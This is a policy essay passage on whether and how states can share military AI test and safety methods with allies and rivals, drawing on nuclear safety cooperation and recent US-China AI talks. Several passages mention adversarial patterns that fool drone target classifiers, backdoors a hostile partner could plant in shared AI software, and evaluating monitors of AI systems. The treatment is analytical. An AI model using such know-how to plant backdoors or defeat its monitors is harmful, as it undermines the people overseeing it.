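A test method is of little use to an army that has nobody to run it. Stanley-Lockman observed in 2021 that many allies were investing much less in digital technology than the Pentagon and the gap was growing. People who understand both AI and defence policy are scarce, so governments may not want to send them abroad, even when they would learn a lot from the posting.

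Live trials also need a range, aircraft and often many months of flying. A small country could rent time at an ally's range under a test and evaluation agreement. Europe already had more than 100 testing facilities in 2021, and the European Defence Agency kept a database of them. The country would still need to run some trials at home, in its own climate and with its own crews.

Short visits are often more realistic than postings of several years. A team could spend two weeks helping the recipient with its first test, then answer questions remotely. Armies can also practise working together on less sensitive projects. The United States and Singapore began their military AI cooperation in 2019 with disaster relief, where both governments had fewer secrets to protect. In a joint research scheme, the United States offered up to $3 million and Britain up to £1.5 million for academic work on how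 people and machines cooperate.

The transferring state may also be short of testers. The Pentagon's independent test office is already short of staff after the 2025 cuts, so lending two people to an ally would leave more work for the rest. A joint programme would probably have to pay for extra testers.

Sharing may mostly help the allies that need it least. Britain can start using a new method quickly because it already has an AI institute, test ranges and experienced engineers. A country without these might gain more from the same method, but only after years of training.

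### The fear of a supplier's switch

Even a recipient with good engineers may not trust the supplier. Cole and Wilkinson report that fears of a "kill switch" were circulating in Westminster in 2026, as some British policymakers worried about growing dependence on an unreliable American ally. Cole and Wilkinson do not claim that anyone has found such a switch in British equipment.

A supplier can stop a system without a hidden switch, by cutting off access to a model that runs on its own computers or by refusing to renew a monthly software licence. It can also stop sending updates, so that a classifier becomes less accurate as the enemy changes its equipment. European politicians raised a similar fear about the American F-35 fighter in 2025. The Pentagon's programme office denied that the aircraft had a kill switch, but its foreign owners still depended on American software updates and spare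 parts.

This fear complicates work on shutdown, because the mechanism that keeps a weapon under control can also let a foreign government veto its use. A drone that needs fresh permission every ten minutes is safer than one that doesn't. But if the permission comes from a server in Virginia, the drone's British commander can use it only as long as the US government agrees. Britain can keep the safety benefit and avoid the American veto if the commander's own staff create and hold the codes.

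Buyers can ask to generate their own codes, run the model on their own computers and keep the source code. They can also disconnect the system from its supplier for a month to see whether it still works, which would expose a licence check or a dependence on a remote server. This test would not reveal a secret command that nobody sent during it, so buyers would also want to inspect the code and keep the system on an isolated network.

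Isolation would also prevent a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault from turning the feature off remotely. The supplier would have to tell the buyer and hope that someone acted on the message. Allies could agree on a procedure in which the supplier sends an urgent warning and an officer of the receiving country decides whether to disable the system. This takes longer than a remote shutdown, and even an hour's delay may matter if the fault is in a missile interceptor.

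Test methods are easier to accept than complete systems because a recipient can run them without connecting them to a weapon. A test program could still contain malicious code or send the results back to the ally that supplied it, so the recipient should run it on a computer with no outside connection.

### A test suite on its way to Norway

A hypothetical American laboratory has built a robustness suite for drones that recognise vehicles, and Norway wants to use it on its own drone. The two countries had a test and evaluation agreement in 2021, but the AUKUS exemption does not cover Norway. The laboratory first divides the suite into parts so that the most sensitive part does not delay the rest.

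| Part of the suite | Main obstacle | What Norway receives |
|---|---|---|
| Written test procedure | Security review before publication | The full procedure |
| Program that adds snow, fog or paint patterns to images | A contractor owns some of the code | A licensed copy that runs offline |
| 3,000 images from American operations | Classification | Nothing; Norway takes its own pictures |
| Results for an American classifier | Classification | A list of conditions to test, without failure rates |
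| Visit by two engineers | Export approval | Two weeks of training, once the State Department agrees |

Filing the applications at the same time shortens the wait. Suppose the security review takes two months, export approval three, the contractor's consent four, and Norwegian clearance for the visitors three. The suite arrives after a year if each office waits for the one before, but after four months if they all start together. A maker that updates its classifier every month would have released 12 versions in the first case and four in the second.

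The delay harms some parts of the suite more than others. A paint pattern that fooled last year's American classifier may not fool this year's Norwegian one. The program that searches for such patterns will remain useful for longer, because the Norwegians can run it on each new version of their classifier.

Keeping the 3,000 images in the United States protects military secrets and also preserves the images' value as a test, which they would lose if the maker of the Norwegian drone trained its classifier on them. It would be better for Norwegian testers, who know more about snow than the Americans do, to collect their own images and keep them from the maker.

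The maker agrees to let the testers submit images and see the model's answers but won't give them its weights. The testers therefore can't use the most efficient search for paint patterns, which relies on the model's internals. They can still search by trial and error, but this takes many more attempts and leaves them less confident that they have found the worst case.

Norway then has to decide how much testing it can do. To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 in snow, in fog and at night, it must test the classifier on 2,995 images for each condition, or 8,985 in all, and find no mistakes. A computer can process them in an afternoon, but people must first collect and label them. The testers also fly 300 live trials, which take a month at ten flights a day, to check that the program's artificial snow affects the classifier as real snow does.

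Suppose Norwegian researchers discover that snow on a truck's roof makes a drone's classifier mistake the truck for a missile launcher. American crews in Alaska would benefit from knowing this, because their drones may make the same mistake. But Norway would probably classify the result, and the Americans would have to ask for it.

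## What happened when nuclear safety devices were offered to rivals?

Even close allies need licences, clearances and a contractor's consent before they can exchange a test suite. Rivals face the same obstacles and also expect each other to spy. Yet several times the United States has shared methods of protecting nuclear weapons with states it did not trust. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

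| Recipient state | When | What the United States shared | How | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1962–63 | The idea of a coded lock | A speech and a scientists' meeting | Designs |
| China | 1990s | No advanced locks | Contacts between laboratories | The advanced locks China asked for |
| Pakistan | After 2001 | Basic protection worth about $100 million | Equipment and training | Advanced devices |
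| Russia | 1994–2007 | Methods for guarding, moving and monitoring warheads | Joint projects and visits | Classified information |

Pakistan was an uneasy partner of the United States more than a rival, so only three of the cases fit the question exactly.

### Locks, sensors and weak links

A permissive action link prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy wanted these locks because the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies in Europe. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried about "an ally seizing a weapon" and "a psychotic attempt to fire one". In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (6 June 1962), Kennedy committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those for American forces.

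The early electromechanical locks took a four-digit code. A thief who needed ten seconds per guess could try all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours. According to the website Nuclear Weapon Archive, later types take six digits and lock up after a limited number of attempts. If the limit were five, the thief's chance of guessing the code would be one in 200,000.

An environmental sensing device responds to physical events instead of a code. It prevents a weapon from detonating until its sensors detect the conditions of a real delivery, in the right order and within set limits. For a missile warhead, those conditions might be the acceleration of launch, then free fall, then the pressures and temperatures of descent, a sequence that a warehouse fire would not produce.

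*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) separates technologies that restrict the use of a weapon from those that prevent accidents. A coded lock restricts use, but it gives little protection in a crashed bomber, where heat or a stray current might set off the weapon without anyone entering a code. To prevent such accidents, engineers use "weak links", components in the firing system that fail under abnormal heat or shock. They fail before the weapon's other protection does, which disables the weapon. Weak links do not prevent a mentally unstable officer from deliberately setting off an undamaged weapon.

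Environmental sensors help prevent a fire or electrical fault from detonating a warhead. They also hinder a thief who has the code but no missile to launch the warhead on.

The locks also made it politically acceptable to spread more nuclear weapons. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had halted deliveries of the weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to install the locks. This effect is close to the risk compensation described earlier.

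### The Soviet Union, China and Pakistan

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech. Soviet scientists heard more in 1963 at a meeting of Pugwash, a series of conferences where researchers from both blocs discussed arms control. The Americans did not hand over a lock or a wiring diagram, but once Soviet engineers knew that a coded switch in the arming circuit was practical, they could design one for their own weapons.

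The Soviet Union later had coded locks, but it is hard to tell how much the American disclosure contributed. Soviet leaders had strong reasons to keep generals from firing nuclear weapons without permission, so they might have reached the same solution anyway. Still, the United States gave up so little by disclosing the information that even a small chance of success would have justified it.

In the 1990s, Chinese scientists asked the United States for advanced locks for nuclear weapons, but the Americans did not provide them. American and Chinese weapons laboratories were holding exchanges at the time on arms control and the protection of nuclear material. The exchanges began in 1994 and ended in 1999, when a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

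Some contact resumed later, mostly on nuclear material and civilian facilities. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, says the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. Strategic competition has since disrupted official engagement, but the centre hosted a dialogue of non-government experts in July 2026.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that terrorists might obtain a Pakistani nuclear weapon. It provided about $100 million in aid, reportedly including helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training for guards. American officials debated adding advanced locks for the weapons but did not provide them. Pakistani officers had reason to be wary of such help, since a foreign lock might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon, and foreign engineers might learn where the weapons were. British politicians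 had a similar worry about conventional equipment in 2026, when they feared an American "kill switch".

The package dealt with only part of the danger, because fences and trained guards make a weapon harder to steal but not harder to use once stolen.

### Fifteen years of work with Russia

Cooperation with Russia lasted much longer than the exchanges with China. It started with fear of what might happen to Soviet warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. In late 1991 Congress created the Nunn-Lugar programme to help transport, store and destroy Soviet weapons safely. One early product was an armoured blanket for protecting warheads from gunfire. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons* describes a demonstration in May 1992 at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for much of the engineering around a warhead, in which the blanket stopped a bullet.

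*A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, collected the memories of scientists and officials from both countries. Their account should be read with some caution because most of them speak warmly of their own work from two decades earlier, but they also report quarrels and failures.

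Russian specialists visiting in December 1992 proposed talks on dismantling warheads safely. Governments were slow to answer, so Sandia used its own funds to start smaller projects on less sensitive topics. By the end of September 1993, it had 40 projects under way, worth $500,000 in total. One American participant says that no one in Washington was willing to refuse permission, though many officials still regarded Russia as an enemy.

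The scientists' progress made the diplomacy easier. The US and Russian governments needed only three short rounds of negotiation in 1994 to reach a formal agreement, which they signed that December. The *Agreement on the Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety and Security* (1994) covered how to take warheads apart safely, how to protect warheads and their parts "through external means", and how to decide what information about warhead design was safe to publish.

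The agreement allowed the two sides to exchange only unclassified information. They could still mark it as sensitive, and the recipient then had to restrict access and get consent before passing it to a third country. A state that received advice also gave up the right to sue if the advice caused damage. A further protocol in 1996 extended the scientific work. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), its rules limited the work to unclassified subjects and required the scientists to avoid direct applications to warheads.

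The most ambitious result was a system for monitoring warheads in their containers. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the Russian defence ministry directorate that stores the warheads had no central, automated inventory when technical talks on the subject began, and its storage sites faxed their data to headquarters.

Russian institutes and companies designed a monitoring system called AMIS for use in storage and on the road, and Sandia built a comparable one. Each side then tested the other's system and found that both worked and had similar functions. In a larger project called TOBOS, the directorate's specialists tested versions of AMIS for storage buildings, trucks and trains at a military research centre in northern St Petersburg. One of the Russian engineers told Hecker that the defence ministry later adopted some of the technologies at its own facilities.

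A former American official recalls that funding for cooperation and the list of permitted topics were already shrinking by the start of fiscal year 2003, and that worries about liability were delaying contracts. The Nunn-Lugar agreement with Russia expired in June 2013. The White House's *United States and the Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) announced a replacement. The new agreement left out joint work on protecting warheads, for which Russia would now "take full responsibility", according to an American statement carried in Scoop's *New Legal Framework for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*. By October 2014, the head of the US nuclear security agency was saying that events in Crimea and eastern Ukraine had "put a damper" on contacts between laboratories, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2014) reported.

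### Ding's explanation

Ding argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is. A speech is enough to share the concept of a simple device with a rival. A device built into the weapon has to work with the particular circuits, explosives and materials around it. To share one, engineers have to pass on tacit knowledge and discuss details that could reveal weaknesses, which they will do only with people they trust.

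He therefore gives much of the credit for the Russian case to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while a team from the other side measured the blast with its own instruments. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, the two countries were comparing ways to measure an explosion's size so that they could agree on how to verify a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

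Evgeny Avrorin, a leading Russian weapons scientist, told Hecker that the experiment shaped all the cooperation that followed. He recalled that the Soviet scientists feared the cables used to measure the explosion would also pick up electromagnetic signals that revealed secrets about the device, but they could not easily explain why without revealing something secret. The two sides eventually agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the measurement did not need, and in solving the problem they learned how to discuss a secret without disclosing it.

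The two sides could build this kind of trust while remaining wary of each other. The Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) records that both delegations included intelligence agents and that the Soviet visitors caused tension among the site's workers. Wade, who took part in the negotiations, nevertheless thought the relationships mattered after the Soviet Union collapsed.

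An expert who is not allowed to reveal a design can sometimes help through "negative guidance", in which a foreign engineer describes an approach and the expert says only whether it is a mistake. The political scientist Richard Ullman reported in 1989 that American officials had used this method to help France's nuclear weapons programme.

Negative guidance can convey a lot, because three yes-or-no answers can pick out one of eight possible designs. But it works only if the recipient is willing to describe its own weapons first. France was a US ally, but a Chinese or Pakistani engineer would have had to trust that the Americans were listening in order to improve the lock and not to find a way around it.

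### Do the four cases support it?

The Soviet case fits Ding's explanation well. The United States shared the idea of the lock with the Soviet Union within months of the Cuban missile crisis, so sharing it cannot have required good political relations. The other cases support the explanation less clearly.

Three of the cases involved something more complex than an early lock, and only the Russian one succeeded. Suppose a researcher considered five possible explanations, each with an independent 50% chance of matching any given case. Each would have a one-in-eight chance of matching all three cases, and the chance that at least one would do so is about 49%. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence. Ding relies more on the detailed history of each case than on the count, which is the right way to treat so few cases, but the potential supplier was the same state in all of them. Britain,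 France or China might have behaved differently.

Russia differed from China and Pakistan in several ways besides trust. The Soviet collapse made the danger urgent, because warheads were moving by rail from newly independent states back to Russia. It also left Russian laboratories short of money. Yuri Barmakov, who directed one of them, told Hecker that his institute's first motives were curiosity and "materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts helped a great deal. Another Russian participant denied that the main reasons were economic. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 had also led Russian specialists to look for technical safeguards, and they thought the Americans were ahead.

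Ding replies to the argument from the Soviet collapse that the experiment that built the trust took place three years earlier. This is a good answer to the claim that American money bought the whole relationship. But Hecker (2017) traces the experiment itself to a political decision, Mikhail Gorbachev's choice to reach out to Ronald Reagan while the Soviet economy was in trouble. One Russian scientist in the roundtable remembers thinking that the experiment was a one-off whose importance would fade. He credits the next push to the American secretary of state's visit in 1992 and the exchange of laboratory directors that followed.

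American law is another possible explanation. The Atomic Energy Act restricts what officials may tell foreigners about nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states to help any country build them, except the five nuclear powers it recognises. These rules could explain why Pakistan, which is outside the treaty, did not get advanced locks. They explain the refusal to help China less well, because China is one of the five.

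Ding's account includes a fair answer to the legal explanation, which is that governments can find legal ways to share when they want to. They did so with France, and they wrote a new agreement for Russia. But the law still hindered Russian and American engineers who trusted each other. Russian officials believed that the United States had promised them high-speed computers, and a senior official in the US Energy Department tried to get the computers for them. The State and Commerce departments prohibited the transfer, and the disappointment soured relations for years.

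Domestic politics probably explains why the Chinese exchange ended, since accusations of spying made it impossible to defend in Congress. It explains less well why China had not received advanced locks in the previous five years. A defender of Ding could add that the Russian contacts were deep enough to survive Russia's 1998 financial crisis. They fared much worse after the annexation of Crimea, which suggests that friendships between engineers can sustain a programme when money is short but not when their governments are in serious conflict.

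A more basic problem is that Ding's thesis is about devices built into the weapon, while the 1994 agreement covered protection from outside and limited the exchange to unclassified information. TOBOS monitored warheads in their containers, and the blankets, railway cars and emergency equipment also stayed outside the warhead. Russian engineers had designed AMIS themselves, so even that monitoring project was closer to comparing two systems than to transferring one. The public record of the exchange does not show the United States giving Russia an advanced lock or an environmental sensor. The case therefore supports the claim that trust helps rivals work together on sensitive security systems, but it is not a successful test of the claim about built-in devices.

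One episode from the exchange also suggests that complexity may be the wrong thing to measure. In 2000, specialists from the Livermore laboratory described using a common solvent to remove explosives that had stuck to other warhead parts. The Russians said the United States had "given us a gift". The idea was simple enough to pass on in a presentation, as Ding would expect. But the presentation came seven and a half years after the Russians first asked to talk about dismantling, at the first formal workshop on the subject. The delay seems to have been due to how close the subject was to the warhead. Sensitive devices are often also complex, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

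On balance, politics and law decided whether the cooperation could happen and what it could include. Trust between engineers affected how quickly they used the opportunity and how much they gained from it. This is a weaker claim than Ding's, but governments still have a reason to build contacts before they need them. The engineers who already knew each other had projects running in 1993, while officials were still considering whether to negotiate.

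None of the four cases shows how many accidents the sharing prevented. Serious accidents with nuclear weapons are rare and governments hide near misses, so even a very useful device would have little publicly visible effect. The cases are much better evidence about whether safety technology can reach a rival than about its effects there.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of this should carry over to military AI. A government can publish a good idea without negotiating with anyone, and a rival can adopt it without admitting where it came from. A recipient will trust a concept it can develop itself more than a finished device from abroad. Engineers can also have useful conversations if their governments decide in advance what they may discuss.

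A state that shares safety methods may also learn about its rival's safety practices. After a workshop in Russia in June 2000, the American delegation's leader concluded that Russian procedures for dismantling weapons were as rigorous as American ones. The US commission that in 2021 proposed sharing AI safeguards did not know whether Russia and China had serious procedures for testing autonomous weapons. A similar workshop might help answer that question, though a host could show visitors only its best practices.

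Software is also easier to copy and pass on than nuclear safety equipment. A government that shipped armoured blankets to Russia knew how many it had sent, but a program can reach a third country in seconds, and the sender may never find out. The 1994 agreement required consent before anyone passed on sensitive information and limited the number of people with access. Such rules are much harder to enforce for a file. Easy copying helps when the sender wants everyone to have the method, but it doesn't remove the need for tacit knowledge, because a tester who has downloaded a program still has to learn what its results mean for a particular drone.

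Nuclear cooperation also moved at a pace that would be too slow for much of AI. Seven and a half years passed between the Russian proposal and the dismantling workshop, but the delay did little harm because a warhead can stay in service for decades. A developer that updated a model every month would release 90 versions in that time, so advice about how one version behaves would be out of date long before the meeting. A method for testing any version would suit slow diplomacy better because it would stay useful for longer.

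The owners are also different. Governments owned the American and Russian warheads and controlled the laboratories, so two ministers could sign an agreement and tell the laboratories what they might discuss. Many of the most capable AI models belong to companies, which can refuse to share their methods. These companies also employ far more researchers than the small circle of weapons designers the Russians remember, and those researchers change jobs more often. Contact may be easier because AI researchers already read each other's papers and meet at conferences, but a government can't assume that its experts will still work for the same employer when a project starts.

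The most important difference is that a coded lock only has to stop people without the code from using a weapon, while a drone with every code it needs may still mistake a bus for a missile launcher. Environmental sensors are a slightly closer comparison, because they check the circumstances as well as the order. But engineers can specify the physical signature of a missile's flight in advance, and no set of pressures and accelerations distinguishes a bus full of soldiers from one full of schoolchildren.

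## Which AI safety methods could be shared with a rival?

In the nuclear cases, the United States decided separately for each safety method whether to share it with a rival. It publicly described the idea of a coded lock but did not share its advanced locks. Similar decisions are needed for military AI, and research on civilian AI offers a starting point.

### Four risks and four kinds of work

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, examines what a state risks by working with a rival on AI safety research. It leaves the benefits to later studies. Its main example is the United States and China, though all of its authors' institutions are in North America or Europe.

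Joint safety work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in ways neither side wants. It could help the rival catch up or pull ahead. It could also reveal secrets about things other than AI. For example, researchers testing whether a model could attack a country's power grid have to study the grid's defences. A hostile partner could also do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

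Bucknall and colleagues then look for these risks in four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; a hidden flaw lets one side fake compliance | Easier |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend standards to favour their own companies | Easier |
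| Infrastructure | Shared test software or a shared computing centre | A partner misuses it or plants a backdoor | Harder |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's hacking skills | Testers reveal secrets, or ways to get more out of the model | Harder |

Verification is safest when it only confirms a claim whose content both sides already know. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Much of the technology needed to verify claims about AI in this way does not exist yet. Mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification are still inadequate for language models and agents that deal with people.

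Sharing protocols carries little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. Sharing evaluation methods is riskier because developers can build a testing technique into a product. For example, testers trying to measure a language model's best performance found that telling it to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks. Developers have since added the phrase to the standing instructions of some models.

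Bucknall and colleagues still see room for rivals to cooperate in the two harder areas. They think joint work on evaluating the monitors that supervise an AI system, for example, is less risky than joint tests of the system itself. Rivals can also choose harmless subjects, such as a model's tendency to make false statements.

### What changes when the AI is a weapon

These verdicts concern AI safety research in general, and several are less favorable to sharing when the methods are applied to weapons. Safety work can make a system more capable as a side effect. A more capable civilian model may be better at both medicine and hacking, but a rival's improved missile or drone may be used against the state that shared the method.

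Military AI also has fewer subjects that are harmless to share. Even for the protocols, the least risky area, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could leave out detailed practices that touch on national security. For weapons, that would leave little to include, so any common document would have to be quite general.

One of the main proposed remedies is to develop verification tools in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, so that neither side can hide a backdoor. A military can do this with a general test program, but secrecy prevents it from doing so with the software inside a missile.

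Civilian researchers in the United States and China also have better contacts with each other. They write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 more of the foreign co-authors on American AI safety research have come from China than from any other country. The people who test the two countries' weapons have no comparable contact. If Ding is right that sharing safety methods for complex devices requires trust between engineers, the weapons testers would have to build that trust first.

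### A safer recogniser is harder to deceive

Capability gain is any improvement in military performance that a safety method produces in addition to making a system safer. Bucknall and colleagues give the civilian example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the ratings guide its training. The training makes the model less likely to give harmful answers and better at doing what its users ask.

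The military equivalent is adversarial training, which teaches a target recogniser to handle inputs designed to fool it. Suppose a rival's drones see 2,000 buses and 100 camouflaged missile launchers in a month. The recogniser is easily misled by surface patterns, so it mistakes 20 buses for launchers and finds only 20 of the real launchers. After adversarial training, it relies more on shape, so it mistakes only eight buses for launchers and finds 70 of the real ones.

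Training the AI to ignore misleading paint has spared 12 buses and exposed 50 more launchers. Engineers cannot easily separate these effects, because both come from ignoring the paint. If the launchers belong to the state that shared the training method, that state has helped its rival find them.

The choice is harder because sharing helps mainly in peacetime, when a false alarm could start a fight, but does its harm in a war. Suppose a war would do the sharing state 1,000 units of harm, and the rival's better recogniser would raise that to 1,050. If the chance of war is 2% a year with or without sharing, the expected harm is 20 units a year without it and 21 with it. Sharing reduces the expected harm only if it lowers the chance of war below about 1.9%, which means preventing more than one war in 21.

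A safety method can prevent only wars that begin with an accident. If one war in ten would begin that way, the method has to stop nearly half of them to justify sharing it, which would be hard for a better bus detector to do. If the capability gain were 5 instead of 50, stopping one accidental war in 20 would be enough. The calculation leaves out accidents that kill people without starting a war, and preventing those is another reason to share. Even so, a method's capability gain largely determines whether a state can justify giving it to a rival.

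Whether to share a method also depends on which system it improves. A state might want a rival to use the same kind of training in its early-warning network, because a more robust classifier would be less likely to mistake a reflection for a missile. The network would also be harder to deceive before a surprise attack, but that is a drawback only for governments that want to keep the option of attacking first, as some do.

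### Sorting the methods

Four questions help to decide which methods a state could share with a rival: whether the method can be explained in public, whether it is built into the weapon, whether it reveals the giver's weak points, and whether it raises the receiver's fighting power. A government can release an idea without negotiating if it can explain it in public. If the method is built into the weapon, engineers may have to discuss the weapon's design. The answers below are the author's own judgements. Bucknall and colleagues support only one of them, the low rating for incident reports, and they were writing about civilian reports.

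| Method | Can the idea be explained in public? | Is it built into the weapon? | Does it reveal the giver's weak points? | Does it raise the receiver's fighting power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident-report formats | Yes | No | Only once filled in | Hardly |
| Test-planning statistics | Yes | No | No | Slightly |
| Assurance-case templates | Yes | No | Only once filled in | Slightly |
| Lost-link rules | Yes, in general terms | Yes | The exact settings do | Slightly, if the drone turns back |
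| Runtime monitors | Yes, in general terms | Yes | The exact limits do | Somewhat |
| Interpretability tools | Mostly | No | The results do | Somewhat |
| Robustness training | Yes | Yes, in the trained model | The choice of attacks does | Yes |
| Red-team findings | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The methods in the top three rows are the easiest to share, as long as the forms are blank. A rival could learn from a completed assurance case how much jamming a drone can withstand, while the blank template shows only that the drone's maker should consider jamming.

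However, the rival may already know many of these methods. The statistics of failure-free trials are in textbooks, so Chinese and Russian engineers can learn them without American help. Methods that are safe to share are often safe because they are widely known. Sharing incident-report formats is still useful, even if each side could write a good one alone, because much of their value comes from both sides using the same one. Two armies that mean the same thing by "loss of control" can understand each other's messages in an emergency.

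Lost-link rules are probably the most useful of the methods built into the weapon. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish leaders called it deliberate, while Belarus, Russia's ally, said jamming had sent drones off course. If both sides had announced that their drones turn away from the nearest foreign border when they lose contact, there might have been fewer crossings, and a lost signal would have been a weaker excuse for those that still occurred.

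Such a rule reduces accidents, but it also makes the other side more likely to treat each remaining one as an attack, because a larger share of crossings are deliberate. Suppose 100 drones cross a border in a year, 80 by accident and 20 on purpose. If the rule prevents 90% of the accidents, 8 accidental and 20 deliberate crossings remain, and the deliberate share rises from 20% to 71%. The rule therefore works best alongside a telephone line on which the drone's owner can quickly admit a mistake.

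A government should announce only the general rule behind a safety method and keep its exact settings secret. If an enemy knew that a drone circled for exactly ten minutes at a certain height before turning back, it would know when and where to shoot. A government could likewise share the principle of a runtime monitor, which any engineering student can learn, but should withhold the monitor's limits because they show how close the weapon may go to a border.

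It is harder to say whether interpretability tools could be shared. Researchers publish most of the general ones, and a rival could use them to find out that its image recogniser relies on snow in the image. Fixing that fault would make the weapon both safer and more effective. The rival could also use the tools to look for weaknesses in a model from a captured drone.

A state should be least willing to share red-team findings about its own weapons. If it knows of a flaw in a rival's weapon, whether it should tell the rival depends on the system. Telling the rival that its drones cannot see trucks under a certain netting would give up an advantage and might reveal how the state found out. Warning the rival that its nuclear early-warning software reacts to a common kind of satellite glare could be worthwhile despite those drawbacks.

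### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say that the two leaders also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. That goes further than the White House's account of the meeting, which mentions human control over the decision and prudence in developing military AI. The difference matters because a president could keep full control of the decision and still receive false information from an AI early-warning system.

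In September 2026, China and the United States held a first AI dialogue within their trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. At a summit in Washington the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

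Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). This is the closest the talks have come to sharing safety engineering. Such practices fall under protocols, one of the easier areas to share, and they concern commercial models, though armies also build agents on those. A finance minister and a vice premier for the economy lead the dialogue, so it is unlikely to cover drone testing.

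The incident channel may be more useful for weapons. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the same preview, imagines American or Chinese AI agents getting into the other country's infrastructure, and says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel would at least give them a way to try. But the investor Stephen Wu asks who would answer the call and what counts as an incident, since the word could cover a stolen model, a computer intrusion or a market crash.

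Chinese negotiators seem to have similar questions in mind. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on a person involved in the Chinese side of the talks and expects the two countries to discuss what makes a risk serious and which losses of control they must report. They would also need to settle how quickly to report, what information to share, and what happens if one side keeps quiet. The answers would come close to the incident-report format in the table, which armed forces could adapt for incidents such as a stray drone.

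Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applied the agreement to "any military decisions" that AI makes, but later said that no "major military operation" should start without a person.

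Under the narrower version, a general could approve an offensive in the morning and leave thousands of drones to pick targets until the evening. Even the broader version guarantees less than it seems to, because people were involved in both Patriot shootings in 2003.

The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would be or when they would apply. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would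 work.

It is unconfirmed whether the next session of the dialogue took place. UDN gave the date as the 27th, apparently of November. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, still described it as planned for that month. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, so contact between the leaders continued either way.

### Chinese and Russian positions

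China's government has said more about controlling military AI than about testing it. In a position paper for a UN weapons conference in December 2021, it called for weapons to stay under human control and for people to be able to halt them at any time. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as having several features at once, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they keep learning in ways that exceed human expectations.

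The lack of an off switch and the ability to change after testing are both familiar safety problems. But a weapon counts as unacceptable only if it has all the listed features, so adding an off switch would be enough to avoid that label. A state that gave China a better way to stop its drones would make them safer and also help them qualify as acceptable.

Chinese defence experts have been fairly open about their doubts that AI is trustworthy enough for combat. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found such doubts in many of the dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare that he reviewed in 2024. This suggests that a published test method would find interested readers in China, though it does not show how the Chinese military tests its weapons.

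Some of the Chinese debate about civilian AI is also moving towards testing. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before they release a system. If two governments agreed on these requirements for chatbots, they could use the same terms to discuss weapons.

Russia has been more resistant. It voted against the UN General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. It accepts that people should control such weapons, but wants each state to decide how. That position rules out foreign inspectors and probably binding test standards, but it would not stop a Russian engineer from copying a published method.

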